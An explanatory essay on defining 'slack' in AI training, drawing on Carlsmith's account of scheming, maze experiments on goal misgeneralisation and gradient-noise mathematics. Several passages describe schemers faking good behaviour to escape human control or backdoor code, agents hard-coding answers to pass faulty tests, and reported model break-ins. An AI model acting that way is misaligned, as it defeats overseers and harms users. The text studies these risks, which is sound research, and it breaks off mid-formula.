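# Slack in AI training: how large must a loss difference be before training acts on it?

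## What slack in training means and why it needs a definition

In discussions of AI training, slack is the room that a training process leaves for models that earn less than the best achievable reward. People use the word when they try to predict which goals an AI system will have after training. Several goals can lead to nearly the same behaviour during training, and a model with one of them will often score slightly higher than a model with another. That small difference determines which goal the trained model has if the run has little slack, but if the run has a lot, the model may well end up with the lower-scoring goal. People mostly use the word without saying how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering.

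### How training changes a model

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Training changes the parameters a little at a time. The developer chooses a loss, which measures how badly the model did on a piece of data. An optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, computes which small change to each one would lower the loss, then makes those changes. Each round of changes is an update, and the learning rate sets its size. Computing the loss on all the data before every update would take too much computation, so the optimiser uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, to estimate the best direction in which to change the parameters. The random error in that estimate is minibatch noise.

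Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a large body of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model produces behaviour and a grader gives it a score, called the reward. The grader might be a person, another model or, for code, a set of tests. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the current model generates a batch of attempts, the grader evaluates them, the optimiser updates the model's parameters, and the updated model generates the next batch. Each complete attempt is an episode. For an agent that uses tools, an episode alternates between the model's actions, such as running a command, and what the environment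 returns, such as the command's output. RL training aims to raise reward and pretraining aims to lower loss, so a difference in reward is equivalent to a difference in loss with the sign flipped.

### Carlsmith's account

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses slack as background to its main subject, schemers. These are models that perform well in training as a means to some later goal of their own, typically one that requires power. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that standard methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme. He uses "reward" loosely, for whatever signal the optimiser computes updates from, so his remarks cover pretraining as well as RL.

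Carlsmith uses "slack" to describe how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Training with little slack pushes a model "ruthlessly and relentlessly" towards that maximum. He applies the idea to cases where someone predicts that training will produce a certain kind of model, and a critic objects that such a model would earn less reward than its abilities allow. This objection is strong if training has little slack but weak if it has a lot, because training could then still produce models that fall short of the maximum. For the same reason, more slack should make anyone predicting the result less sure of it.

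He compares two firms. One is a financial company that fires people as soon as their profits fall behind, so those who remain think about profit all day, or perhaps about what their supervisors take to be profit. At the other, people drink martinis at lunch and work on projects only loosely connected to the business, and they keep their jobs as long as they sometimes bring in some money. The remark about supervisors is important because heavy pressure selects for the measured score, so if the measure is faulty, the people who remain will be good at scoring well on it.

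Carlsmith then concedes that the distinction is rough: "I don't have a great way of making it much more precise." He adds that thinking in these terms may mislead.

That is a fairly large concession, because a good part of his report depends on the idea. One of his arguments against expecting schemers is that they have to reason from "I want this later thing" to "I should do well in training", a step an honest model can skip. To estimate how much extra computation this takes, Carlsmith imagined a network that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and spends ten of them on this reasoning, or about 0.1% of the computation. But a schemer might also get by with a simpler goal, since so many goals would motivate scheming and training could settle on one that is easy to represent. He estimated that this would save no more than 0.0001% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter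 model. Percentages of computation and of parameters are not directly comparable, and he called the calculation hazy, but he concluded that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

The conclusion matters only if training is sensitive to differences of that size, and Carlsmith was not convinced it is. He thought mundane choices, such as how long a scratchpad (space for written reasoning) the developer gives the model or how early the developer stops the run, could easily outweigh both effects. The argument depends on both the size of the difference and how sensitive training is to it, but he had only a rough figure for the size and no estimate of the sensitivity. He pointed out that if the differences are lost in the noise, a forecaster is left with their prior beliefs.

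The same gap appears in cases other than scheming. Carlsmith's example is a model that developers train to help people with science, but that might end up with a general drive to satisfy its curiosity. Curiosity is a proxy goal here because it earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. A curious model would sometimes pursue an interesting question instead of a useful one, and so earn slightly less reward. Whether that difference is enough to rule out the curious model again depends on slack.

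He also saw slack in two biological comparisons, though he had some doubt about how far to trust them. Many people could get more pleasure by pursuing it directly, but would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that supplied it. And evolution has so far produced humans who leave far fewer descendants than they could.

The difference between two goals can matter even if models with either would score within a fraction of a percent of each other in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that goals which lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. For example, two models with identical training scores could exploit flaws in their tests for different reasons. One may have picked up habits that happened to be rewarded in its training environments, in which case it probably won't come up with unprecedented schemes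 elsewhere. The other may be a reward-seeker, a model that pursues high reward as an end in itself. A more capable reward-seeker would have a reason to use any new route to reward, including manipulating the people who assign it.

### Pressure and coverage

Even with low slack, training can produce a model with a goal the developer didn't intend, as a simple example from Carlsmith shows. A developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in any of the training environments. A model that wants gold coins and a model that wants gold things in general then collect the same objects and earn the same reward. The loss gap between them, meaning the difference in average training loss between two goals at equal capability, is zero, so training pressure can't favor either one, however strong it is. More slack would also allow models that collect fewer coins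 because they sometimes go after red things or waste time thinking before they set off.

A change in the data can tell the two apart. If the developer adds environments where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin, and rewards only coins, the model that loves gold things starts to earn less reward than the other. An episode in which two goals lead to different behaviour and different reward is a distinguishing episode. Carlsmith calls adding such episodes "mundane adversarial training". He claims only that low slack counts against goals that fit the reward poorly on the inputs the model met in training, so it does not count against a wrong goal that fits the reward perfectly on those inputs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* starts from a similar observation, that reward constrains what a model does much more tightly than why it does it. The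 paper treats this as an opportunity, because developers might shape the "why" without preventing the model from getting high reward.

Coverage also comes in degrees, which the gold-coin case doesn't show. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels. In one environment, a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy goal for "go to the cheese". The researchers varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse kept acting as if its goal was the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The figure was roughly the same in a second environment, and in a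 third 1% was enough.

Below those thresholds, training failed to find the cheese-seeking policy even though that policy still earned strictly more reward than the corner-seeking one, which is an example of slack. Carlsmith insisted that coverage and slack are separate ideas, but both matter in any real case. Coverage helps determine how large the gap between two goals is, and slack determines whether a gap of that size makes any difference. The 10% figure comes from small networks in gridworlds and is no guide to the figure for a language model.

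### Whether anyone should want slack

Carlsmith guessed that slack, if it is real, varies between stages of training, and he suspected that pretraining has less of it than RL. He also guessed that developers could reduce it by training for longer and on more data. He leaned towards preferring less slack, because it gives more confidence about what sort of model training will produce, even if that model is bad.

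Some people expect a model to learn an aligned policy even if training occasionally rewards the wrong thing, for instance when human raters give high marks to a misleading answer. With slack, a model can depart from the reward-maximising policy, but the departure could go in any direction, and Carlsmith asked why it should lead to good behaviour in particular. Counting on that seemed to him like "wishful thinking". He allowed that there could be a reason, perhaps that a policy like "just be honest" is simpler or more natural than one with exceptions for whenever lying is rewarded, but he was wary of that answer too.

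*we need to rl less*, a forum post from 2026, takes up the hope that Carlsmith doubted. It responds to a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems to complete their tasks. It attributes these incidents to RL training with tasks at the very edge of a model's ability, which it argues squeezes out everything except completing the task. It proposes training on easier tasks, ones the model gets right about once in four attempts, and giving up the last few percent of performance so that "there will be space for goodness".

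This does contain a reply to Carlsmith's question. The author supposes that many models already want to behave well at some point before the hard RL begins, and that slack protects this motivation. If that is right, a model that departs from maximum reward ends up near where it started. But the reply depends entirely on this supposition, and the incidents don't test it. A fair test would compare models that differ in how hard their developers pushed RL and in little else, and the post offers no such comparison. Neither side can say how much reward a model can forgo, or over how long a run, and still keep its original motivation, because "slack" as currently used doesn't specify an amount.

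### What a definition has to deliver

A useful definition of slack would let us predict which of two candidate motivations a training run will produce, and how confident to be in that prediction. A candidate motivation is a goal or drive that could explain a model's behaviour in training and that the model might end up with. "This run has a lot of slack" is too vague, because we couldn't tell from it whether a 0.1% difference in loss is large enough for training to act on. The definition should also use quantities that someone could estimate, at least roughly.

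It helps to have a single case to try definitions on. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with RL for 10,000 updates, each on 1,000 episodes, and the reward of a single episode has a standard deviation of 0.3. Motivation A is "do what the user asked". Motivation B is "score well on the grader". Agents with A and with B act alike in 99% of episodes. In the other 1%, perhaps because a test is faulty and a hard-coded answer would pass it, an agent with B earns 0.2 more. The average gap is therefore

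$$0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$$

in favour of B. A typical update contains ten distinguishing episodes, and the whole run of ten million episodes contains about 100,000.

The case is invented, but its scale is ordinary. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports runs of 9,000 updates, each on 256 tasks with between 4 and 128 attempts per task, or roughly 1,000 to 33,000 episodes per update. Another set of runs in the same paper used less compute, with 20,000 updates of about 4,000 episodes each. *Part I* (2025), an examination of RL techniques for language-model reasoning, used a run of 500 steps with 1,024 episodes each. Sampling noise is a practical concern at this scale. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, runs with only a few attempts per task could collapse when the batch was small, possibly because the updates were too noisy.

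In the cheese maze and in Carlsmith's curiosity example, reward favoured the intended goal, and slack let the wrong one survive. In the coding example, reward favours the motivation the developer doesn't want, so slack might let the right one survive. Any definition of slack ought to cover both cases.

The two firms suggest why the word has been so hard to pin down, because someone who calls the first firm intense could have in mind its threshold for firing people, the accuracy of its accounts, the mix of people who apply, or the number of reviews that have actually changed who works there. Each has a counterpart in training:

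- As a tolerance in reward, slack is the largest shortfall from the best achievable average reward that a model can have and still be a possible result of training.
- Set against minibatch noise, slack is the range of loss gaps too small to stand out from the random error in the updates.
- As volume in parameter space, slack is the extent to which a lower-scoring motivation can win because far more settings of the parameters produce it.
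- In terms of effective updates, slack is large when the run as a whole barely shifts the odds between the two motivations, where an update that doesn't shift them at all counts as zero however much else it changes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the tolerance definition an exact form. Counting effective updates is inspired by toy models of RL such as the one in *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, where the outcome depends on how rarely the model seeks reward at the start as well as on how much reward the habit brings. All four definitions need the gap between A and B as an input in some form. In the coding example, the gap is 0.002 by assumption, but in a real run somebody would have to work out where such a gap comes from.

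## The loss gap between two motivations, and how much of it training tolerates

Loss is defined for a network with particular parameters, so a motivation such as "do what the user asked" has no loss until someone chooses a network to measure. Many networks could have that motivation, and some would write far better code than others. A natural way to compare two motivations is to consider two coding agents of equal ability, which know the same languages, make the same number of slips and have equal room to think. One tries to do what the user asked, and the other tries to score well on the grader. The loss of each motivation is then its agent's average loss over the data the run actually uses, including any faulty tests. The loss gap is the difference between the two averages.

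Carlsmith includes a similar condition in his definition of a "max-reward goal", which is a goal that earns roughly as much reward as the model's other capabilities allow when pursued on the training data. Without the condition, differences in skill would outweigh differences in motivation. If a completed task is worth 1, one extra failure in every hundred tasks lowers average reward by 0.01, which is five times the gap between A and B in the coding example.

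Holding ability constant when comparing motivations may not always make sense. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one for a payment at the end and the other because he loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the brick-lover, whose tastes and habits bear directly on the work. He put little weight on this argument, but if a model's goals and skills are made up of the same habits, training may be unable to produce "the same agent with a different motivation", and the loss gap is then only an approximation.

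### Where a gap comes from

In the coding example, the gap comes from a flawed reward, and repairing the faulty tests would close it.

An imperfect proxy produces a gap in the opposite direction. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished goal misgeneralisation from the effects of a flawed reward. A model trained on a flawed reward scores well while doing something its developer didn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the model scores badly in new situations because it competently pursues something else. They expected models to pick up proxies that track the reward during training and are easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because the proxy depends on simpler features or is rewarded more often. If such a proxy occasionally fails during training too, a model that follows it will have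 a slightly higher loss than one that pursues the intended goal.

The extra thinking that scheming requires is also a disadvantage, which the literature on schemers calls a speed cost. Carlsmith breaks this thinking into parts. A schemer must decide to do well in training, and it must also check, often and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape human control. He compares this to choosing the moment for a coup in a country where the police watch everyone and keep staging fake opportunities. A schemer that checks too much neglects its task and loses reward. It might also sabotage its work, for example by putting backdoors in code, and then it has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith's estimate that scheming takes about 0.1% of a model's computation counted only the decision to do well in training, not the checking or the sabotage.

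He also saw ways for this disadvantage to shrink. A model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out again for every input, although training might then keep the stored habit and discard the goal that led to it. Developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making traps harder to recognise, but some of these measures amount to using a less capable model.

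We can't infer a loss gap from the share of computation a model uses for scheming, because a schemer with computation to spare may be able to use 0.1% of it on scheming without losing any reward. Carlsmith allows that the extra reasoning could count against schemers in two ways. It may lower their reward, or training may be biased towards models that reason less, regardless of reward. Only lost reward counts towards the loss gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an example of a disadvantage that doesn't lower reward. A schemer needs some machinery for abandoning good behaviour when that behaviour stops serving its goal, but this machinery is never used during training, so it might degrade.

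Some loss gaps are close to zero from the start. Redwood Research describes several motivations that would all do about as well as possible in training. One model might want reward for the whole episode, while another wants only the reward that training credits to its current action. The two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models. They may behave differently, with a small gap in loss, if the developer limits how strongly any one action can be reinforced, which is a common precaution.

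Developers can also close a gap through inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit the behaviour that a flawed grader rewards. Redwood Research suggests that this can bring aligned motivations close to the maximum. In the coding example, the developer would tell the agent that it may pass the tests by any means. An agent that does what the user asked would then also hard-code the answers, and its disadvantage of 0.002 would disappear.

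### Calculating it

Write $p$ for the share of distinguishing episodes and $d$ for the average difference in reward within them. In all other episodes the two agents earn the same, so the average gap over the run is

$$\Delta = p \times d + (1-p) \times 0 = p\,d.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $d = 0.2$, this is the 0.002 in favour of B. It could also come from a difference of 1 in one episode out of 500, or from a difference of 0.002 in every episode. Faulty tests tend to produce rare, large differences, while speed penalties are more likely to produce small ones in nearly every episode.

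A run may contain several kinds of distinguishing episode that pull in different directions, in which case the gap is the sum of their contributions. Suppose the agent with B spends part of every task guessing how the grader works, and that this costs it 0.002 on each of the 99% of tasks where the tests are sound. The gap becomes

$$0.01 \times 0.2 - 0.99 \times 0.002 = 0.00002.$$

A slowdown that would be hard to notice in any single episode has removed 99% of B's advantage. This is one reason to distrust arguments that cite only one advantage of a motivation.

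In RL the gap can also change during the run, because the model makes different attempts as it learns and a developer may repair tests or add harder tasks. A value of $p$ from the start of training may not be accurate at the end.

### Slack as a tolerance

The tolerance definition of slack can now be written exactly. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average reward in training of a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions. A run with tolerance $\varepsilon$ may then end with any policy in the set

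$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, only the best policies are possible outcomes. If the agent with B earns the best achievable reward in the coding example, the agent with A is a possible outcome whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.002.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this definition to work out when a proxy goal can survive training. In their setting, an agent faces many levels, such as different mazes, with a true goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a fixed amount $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, as are a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after training. Total reward in a level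 lies between 0 and 1.

Their first theorem covers ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward on a fixed mixture of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the permitted outcomes include a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. The reason takes one step. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, and in the others it can lose at most 1, so its average shortfall in training is at most

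$$\alpha \times 1 \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the formula for the gap with $d$ set to its worst possible value. If the actual value of $d$ is known, the condition becomes more precise: $\alpha d \le \varepsilon$. In the coding example, the worst case would require a tolerance of 0.01 to be sure that A is a permitted outcome, but the actual value of 0.2 per episode lowers this to 0.002. The mathematics doesn't depend on which goal the developer likes, so the grader's score can replace the true goal here.

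The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward in a given level. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the agent the most expected regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward after training, for any mixture of levels the agent might then meet. Their agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and have zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has at most $\varepsilon$ expected regret on the adversary's mixture, and therefore on every other mixture.

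The adversary in effect raises $p$ to 1, so the gap grows from $p\,d$ to $d$ and is no longer small just because the levels that expose the proxy are rare. If the agent can't see everything relevant about its level, there may be no policy that is perfect on every level, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the agent can't see.

The proposal can rescue the intended goal when the grader is right, but it would make things worse in the coding example, where the grader is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may fail in such corner cases. An adversary that looked for regret in the coding run would find the faulty tests, because those are where the agent with A falls short, and would fill the training data with them. The gap in favour of B would then rise from 0.002 to as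 much as 0.2.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three worlds, each a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. One was the maze where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese placed anywhere | about 10% |
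| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

The researchers varied $\alpha$ and also ran comparisons at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, then scored each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents with a low score might have been bad at mazes, so the researchers also measured how they did on ordinary levels and how well they achieved the proxy. Both scores were high, which means the agents could find their way but were pursuing the proxy instead of the intended goal.

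An episode in Cheese in the Corner lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps contain more than 1.5 million episodes. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the mouse went through at least 15,000 mazes from the distinguishing set, and it still learned to run to the corner.

In Cheese on a Dish, with one distinguishing level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past 200 million steps. With rarer levels, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did worse than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret longer training as a reduction in $\varepsilon$, which fits the improvement at one in a thousand.

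The regret-based methods approximate the adversary. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another also makes edited copies, for example by moving a wall, which can turn one rare level into many similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the intended goal with $\alpha$ at 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some also learned it at lower shares. The editing method did best when the researchers gave it the true maximum reward for each level. It then prevented misgeneralisation in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

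In practice the method isn't given the true maximum, so it has to estimate regret from the best result the agent has ever achieved on a level. In Keys and Chests, this made the editing method worse than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimates were poor and training focused on the wrong levels. Choosing levels where the agent scores low didn't solve the problem. In Cheese in the Corner, this approach led to unsolvable mazes making up about 80% of the store for most values of $\alpha$, and an agent can't learn anything from a maze with no route to the cheese.

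These results refine an older one from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between zero and 2%, so CoinRun left open whether any share of distinguishing levels, however small, would be enough. The maze results show that some shares are too small. An agent that runs right will also hit some coins by accident, so on average it loses less than the full reward on each distinguishing level in CoinRun. A 2% share there therefore corresponds to a gap of less than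 2% of the maximum.

CoinRun also suggests that a network can have more than one motivation. The agent has a part that chooses actions and a part that predicts future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. The predictor gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall.

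### What tolerance these results imply

A failed run gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In Cheese in the Corner, reaching the cheese is worth 1, minus a small discount for each step. A mouse that heads for the corner usually misses the cheese in a distinguishing level, so it loses a little under 1 there on average. The loss is less than 1 because about 7% of those mazes are unsolvable and the mouse sometimes runs into the cheese on its way. Ordinary training produced the corner-seeker when $\alpha$ was 1%, so $\varepsilon$ was at least slightly below 0.01. In Cheese on a Dish, the bound is about 0.001 after 200 million steps. In Keys and Chests, $\alpha$ alone doesn't give a bound, since a mouse that hoards keys may still open the chests later and lose only part of the reward.

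A run that ends with the intended goal puts no upper bound on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which makes the definition hard to refute. The permitted set always contains the best policy along with the worse ones. If a mouse learns to find the cheese when $\alpha$ is 10%, the tolerance could still be 0.1 or more, because the mouse may have been free to learn either goal and happened to learn the right one.

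In a further experiment in Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how easily the agent could notice the dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, which made the dish easier to notice. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to misgeneralisation even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra copies made it much more vulnerable, even though they don't affect reward and so left the loss gap unchanged for any given $\alpha$.

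One could say that the extra grids raised $\varepsilon$, but then $\varepsilon$ depends on how noticeable the dish is, and describes a pair of goals as much as the training run. It seems more natural to me to keep $\varepsilon$ fixed at some larger value, so that both goals were permitted all along and the copies only affected which one the agent learned. The definition then doesn't cover which goal the agent learns, which is the interesting part of the prediction.

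### What is possible and what is likely

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem describes when misgeneralisation is possible and doesn't model the biases of training. Studying possibility suits an engineer who wants a guarantee, but forecasting a model's motivation requires knowing which of the permitted motivations is likely. There is now evidence that the choice among them is far from random.

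Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object, others on one object and then another. An agent that likes crosses and an agent that likes red things do equally well at finding a red cross, so the loss gap between them is zero, as it was with the gold coins. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

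Training had not determined these choices, but they were predictable. A single score per object for each agent predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often, with about 90% accuracy. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents that had trained on two objects kept some attraction to the features of the earlier one, even when the later object shared none of them. If the objects did share a feature, the attraction to that feature grew stronger, and the agents gained little attraction to the new one.

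Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model in which every feature has a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the agent reliably goes for the object, then stops raising them. The later stage doesn't lower the value of an unrelated feature from the earlier one, so that value persists. If a shared feature already makes the new object attractive, the later stage changes little. The model predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages, although they had fitted it only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

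The result that carries over to other systems is that two runs can have the same reward in their final stage, and so the same permitted set, and still produce agents with different goals because their earlier training differed. I wouldn't carry over the particular preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, also a small network in a maze, to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Each of Brown and Young's agents also came from a single run with one random seed.

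Carlsmith suggests that if training is sensitive enough to small advantages, it may not matter which motivation a model acquires first. A schemer could appear early and then get "relentlessly ground down" into a reward-seeker, because the reward-seeker has less reasoning to do. This requires a tolerance $\varepsilon$ smaller than the loss added by the schemer's extra reasoning. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the model may keep whichever motivation it acquires first. Redwood Research likewise expects the choice among equally successful motivations to depend on other properties, which it calls implicit priors. One way to quantify these priors is to estimate how much of parameter space each motivation occupies.

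In practice, $\varepsilon$ also can't be determined from the description of a run. Batch size, learning rate and number of updates presumably all affect it, but the definition doesn't say how. Someone has to finish the run and compare the result with the best achievable reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute that maximum exactly, using a standard shortest-path algorithm in the cheese worlds and, in Keys and Chests, a program that checked all 21,600 sequences in which a mouse could usefully collect the objects. Nobody has a similar procedure for computing the maximum reward of a coding agent.

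Even if someone did, the answer might be useless. Suppose the trained agent earns 0.6 on average and a perfect programmer would earn 0.9. A tolerance wide enough to permit this shortfall of 0.3 would also permit almost any motivation, since 0.3 is 150 times the gap between A and B. Most of the shortfall comes from tasks the agent can't do, so we can't learn much from it about whether training would act on a difference of 0.002 between two equally skilled agents. The tolerance therefore has to be measured from the best reward achievable at the agent's level of ability, just as the loss gap is. For the coding example, the definition then implies only that A may survive if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.002. The definition doesn't use the 10,000 updates, the 1,000 episodes in each or the standard deviation of 0.3.

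## Slack as a loss gap smaller than minibatch noise

Those three numbers determine how noisy the updates are, and noise is one reason why the pressure that Carlsmith describes might not reach small differences. Training can act on a loss gap only through its updates, and the optimiser computes each update from a limited sample. According to the noise definition, a run has slack between two candidate motivations when the gap between them is small compared with the random error from sampling. If $\Delta$ is the gap and $\text{SE}$ is the standard error, meaning the typical size of the random error in an average, the condition is

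$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\text{SE}} \ll 1.$$

Statisticians often treat a difference as distinguishable from chance when its ratio to the random error is about 2 or more. A training run has several kinds of random error, so whether a loss gap passes this test depends on which one we put in the denominator.

### Separate episodes and shared episodes

Suppose a researcher runs the agent with A on 1,000 episodes and the agent with B on a different 1,000, then compares the average rewards. The standard error of the difference is

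$$0.3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.0134.$$

With one batch from each agent, the gap of 0.002 is only 0.15 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of batches, so the researcher would need about 180 batches from each agent before the gap reached two standard errors.

Now suppose both agents face the same 1,000 episodes, and get identical outcomes wherever they act alike. The difference between them is then exactly zero in 99% of episodes and 0.2 in the rest, which gives a standard error of

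$$\frac{0.2\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.00063.$$

The gap is now more than three standard errors, so one batch is enough to show it. Most of the variation in reward comes from hard tasks and bad luck, which affect both agents equally, so it cancels when they share episodes. The result doesn't depend much on how the 0.2 arises. If B earned a full point more in a fifth of the distinguishing episodes and nothing extra in the others, the researcher would need two batches. The assumption that both agents get identical outcomes in all other episodes matters much more. A language model's output is partly random, and if each agent has its own luck on each task, much of the original noise comes back.

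Pretraining resembles the comparison on shared data. The optimiser uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. For each document, the gradient gives the slope of that document's loss in the direction from A to B. Averaging this slope along the straight path between the two networks and multiplying by the distance gives exactly the difference between their losses on the document. A document that every network on the path predicts equally well contributes neither signal nor noise.

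In RL the model produces its own data, and each attempt shows the result of acting on A or on B, never both, so the optimiser has to compare different attempts. Developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) describes as sampling several attempts at a task and judging each against the group's average reward. This removes the variance from differences in task difficulty but leaves the variance from luck within each task. If half of the variance in the coding example came from differences between tasks, the standard deviation would fall from 0.3 to about 0.21.

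Grouping also reduces the number of tasks in each batch. In groups of eight, 1,000 episodes cover only 125 tasks, and if 1% of tasks have faulty tests, about 28% of batches contain no such task. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports a related effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the total number of attempts fixed, making eight attempts at each task gave a noisier gradient than covering more tasks with fewer attempts each, especially when the tasks came from several domains.

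### From noise in reward to noise in an update

The standard measure of noise in an update comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who wanted to know how large a batch was worth using. Let $G$ be the gradient a developer would get from unlimited data, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the gradient varies between examples in every direction of parameter space. Averaging over $n$ independent examples leaves $G$ unchanged and reduces the covariance to $\Sigma/n$. The simple gradient noise scale is

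$$n_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, adds up the variance across all parameters. It has the units of a batch size. When the batch is as large as the noise scale, the random part of the gradient is about as large as the true part. If the loss also curves equally in every direction, the best possible update then brings half the improvement that a noiseless one would. Smaller batches give updates that are mostly noise.

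McCandlish and colleagues measured very different noise scales across tasks. Averaged over training, the scale was about 900 images for recognising handwritten digits, between 1,000 and 20,000 frames for Atari games, and 24 million frames for the five-player version of Dota 2. It also tended to grow during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the variation between examples stays roughly constant.

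For slack, however, only part of the gradient counts. Most of it concerns abilities such as writing correct code, and most of the noise lies in directions that have nothing to do with the choice between A and B. Let $u$ be a direction in parameter space, of length one, that makes the model behave less like an agent with A and more like an agent with B. The push towards B is $u^\top G$, and the variance of that push from one example to the next is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The relevant noise scale is therefore

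$$n_u = \frac{u^\top \Sigma u}{(u^\top G)^2}.$$

McCandlish and colleagues warned that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales, so the noise scale of one component can be far from the overall figure.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of one update

For a policy with a single parameter, we can calculate $u^\top G$ and its noise exactly. At the start of each episode, the agent acts on B with probability $q$ and on A otherwise. The parameter is the log-odds of B, $\theta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Acting on B gives an average reward $\Delta$ higher than acting on A, and the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ in either case.

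REINFORCE, the basic rule for updates in RL, multiplies the reward by the slope of the log-probability of what the agent did. Here the slope is $1-q$ if the agent acted on B and $-q$ if it acted on A. As *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, developers can subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce the noise, and this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. With the average reward as the baseline, episodes with B score $(1-q)\Delta$ above it on average, and episodes with A score $q\Delta$ below it. The average push on $\theta$ is

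$$q(1-q)\,(1-q)\Delta + (1-q)(-q)(-q\Delta) = q(1-q)\Delta.$$

Since $\Delta$ is tiny compared with $\sigma$, almost all of the variance comes from the randomness of the reward, and for a single episode it is about

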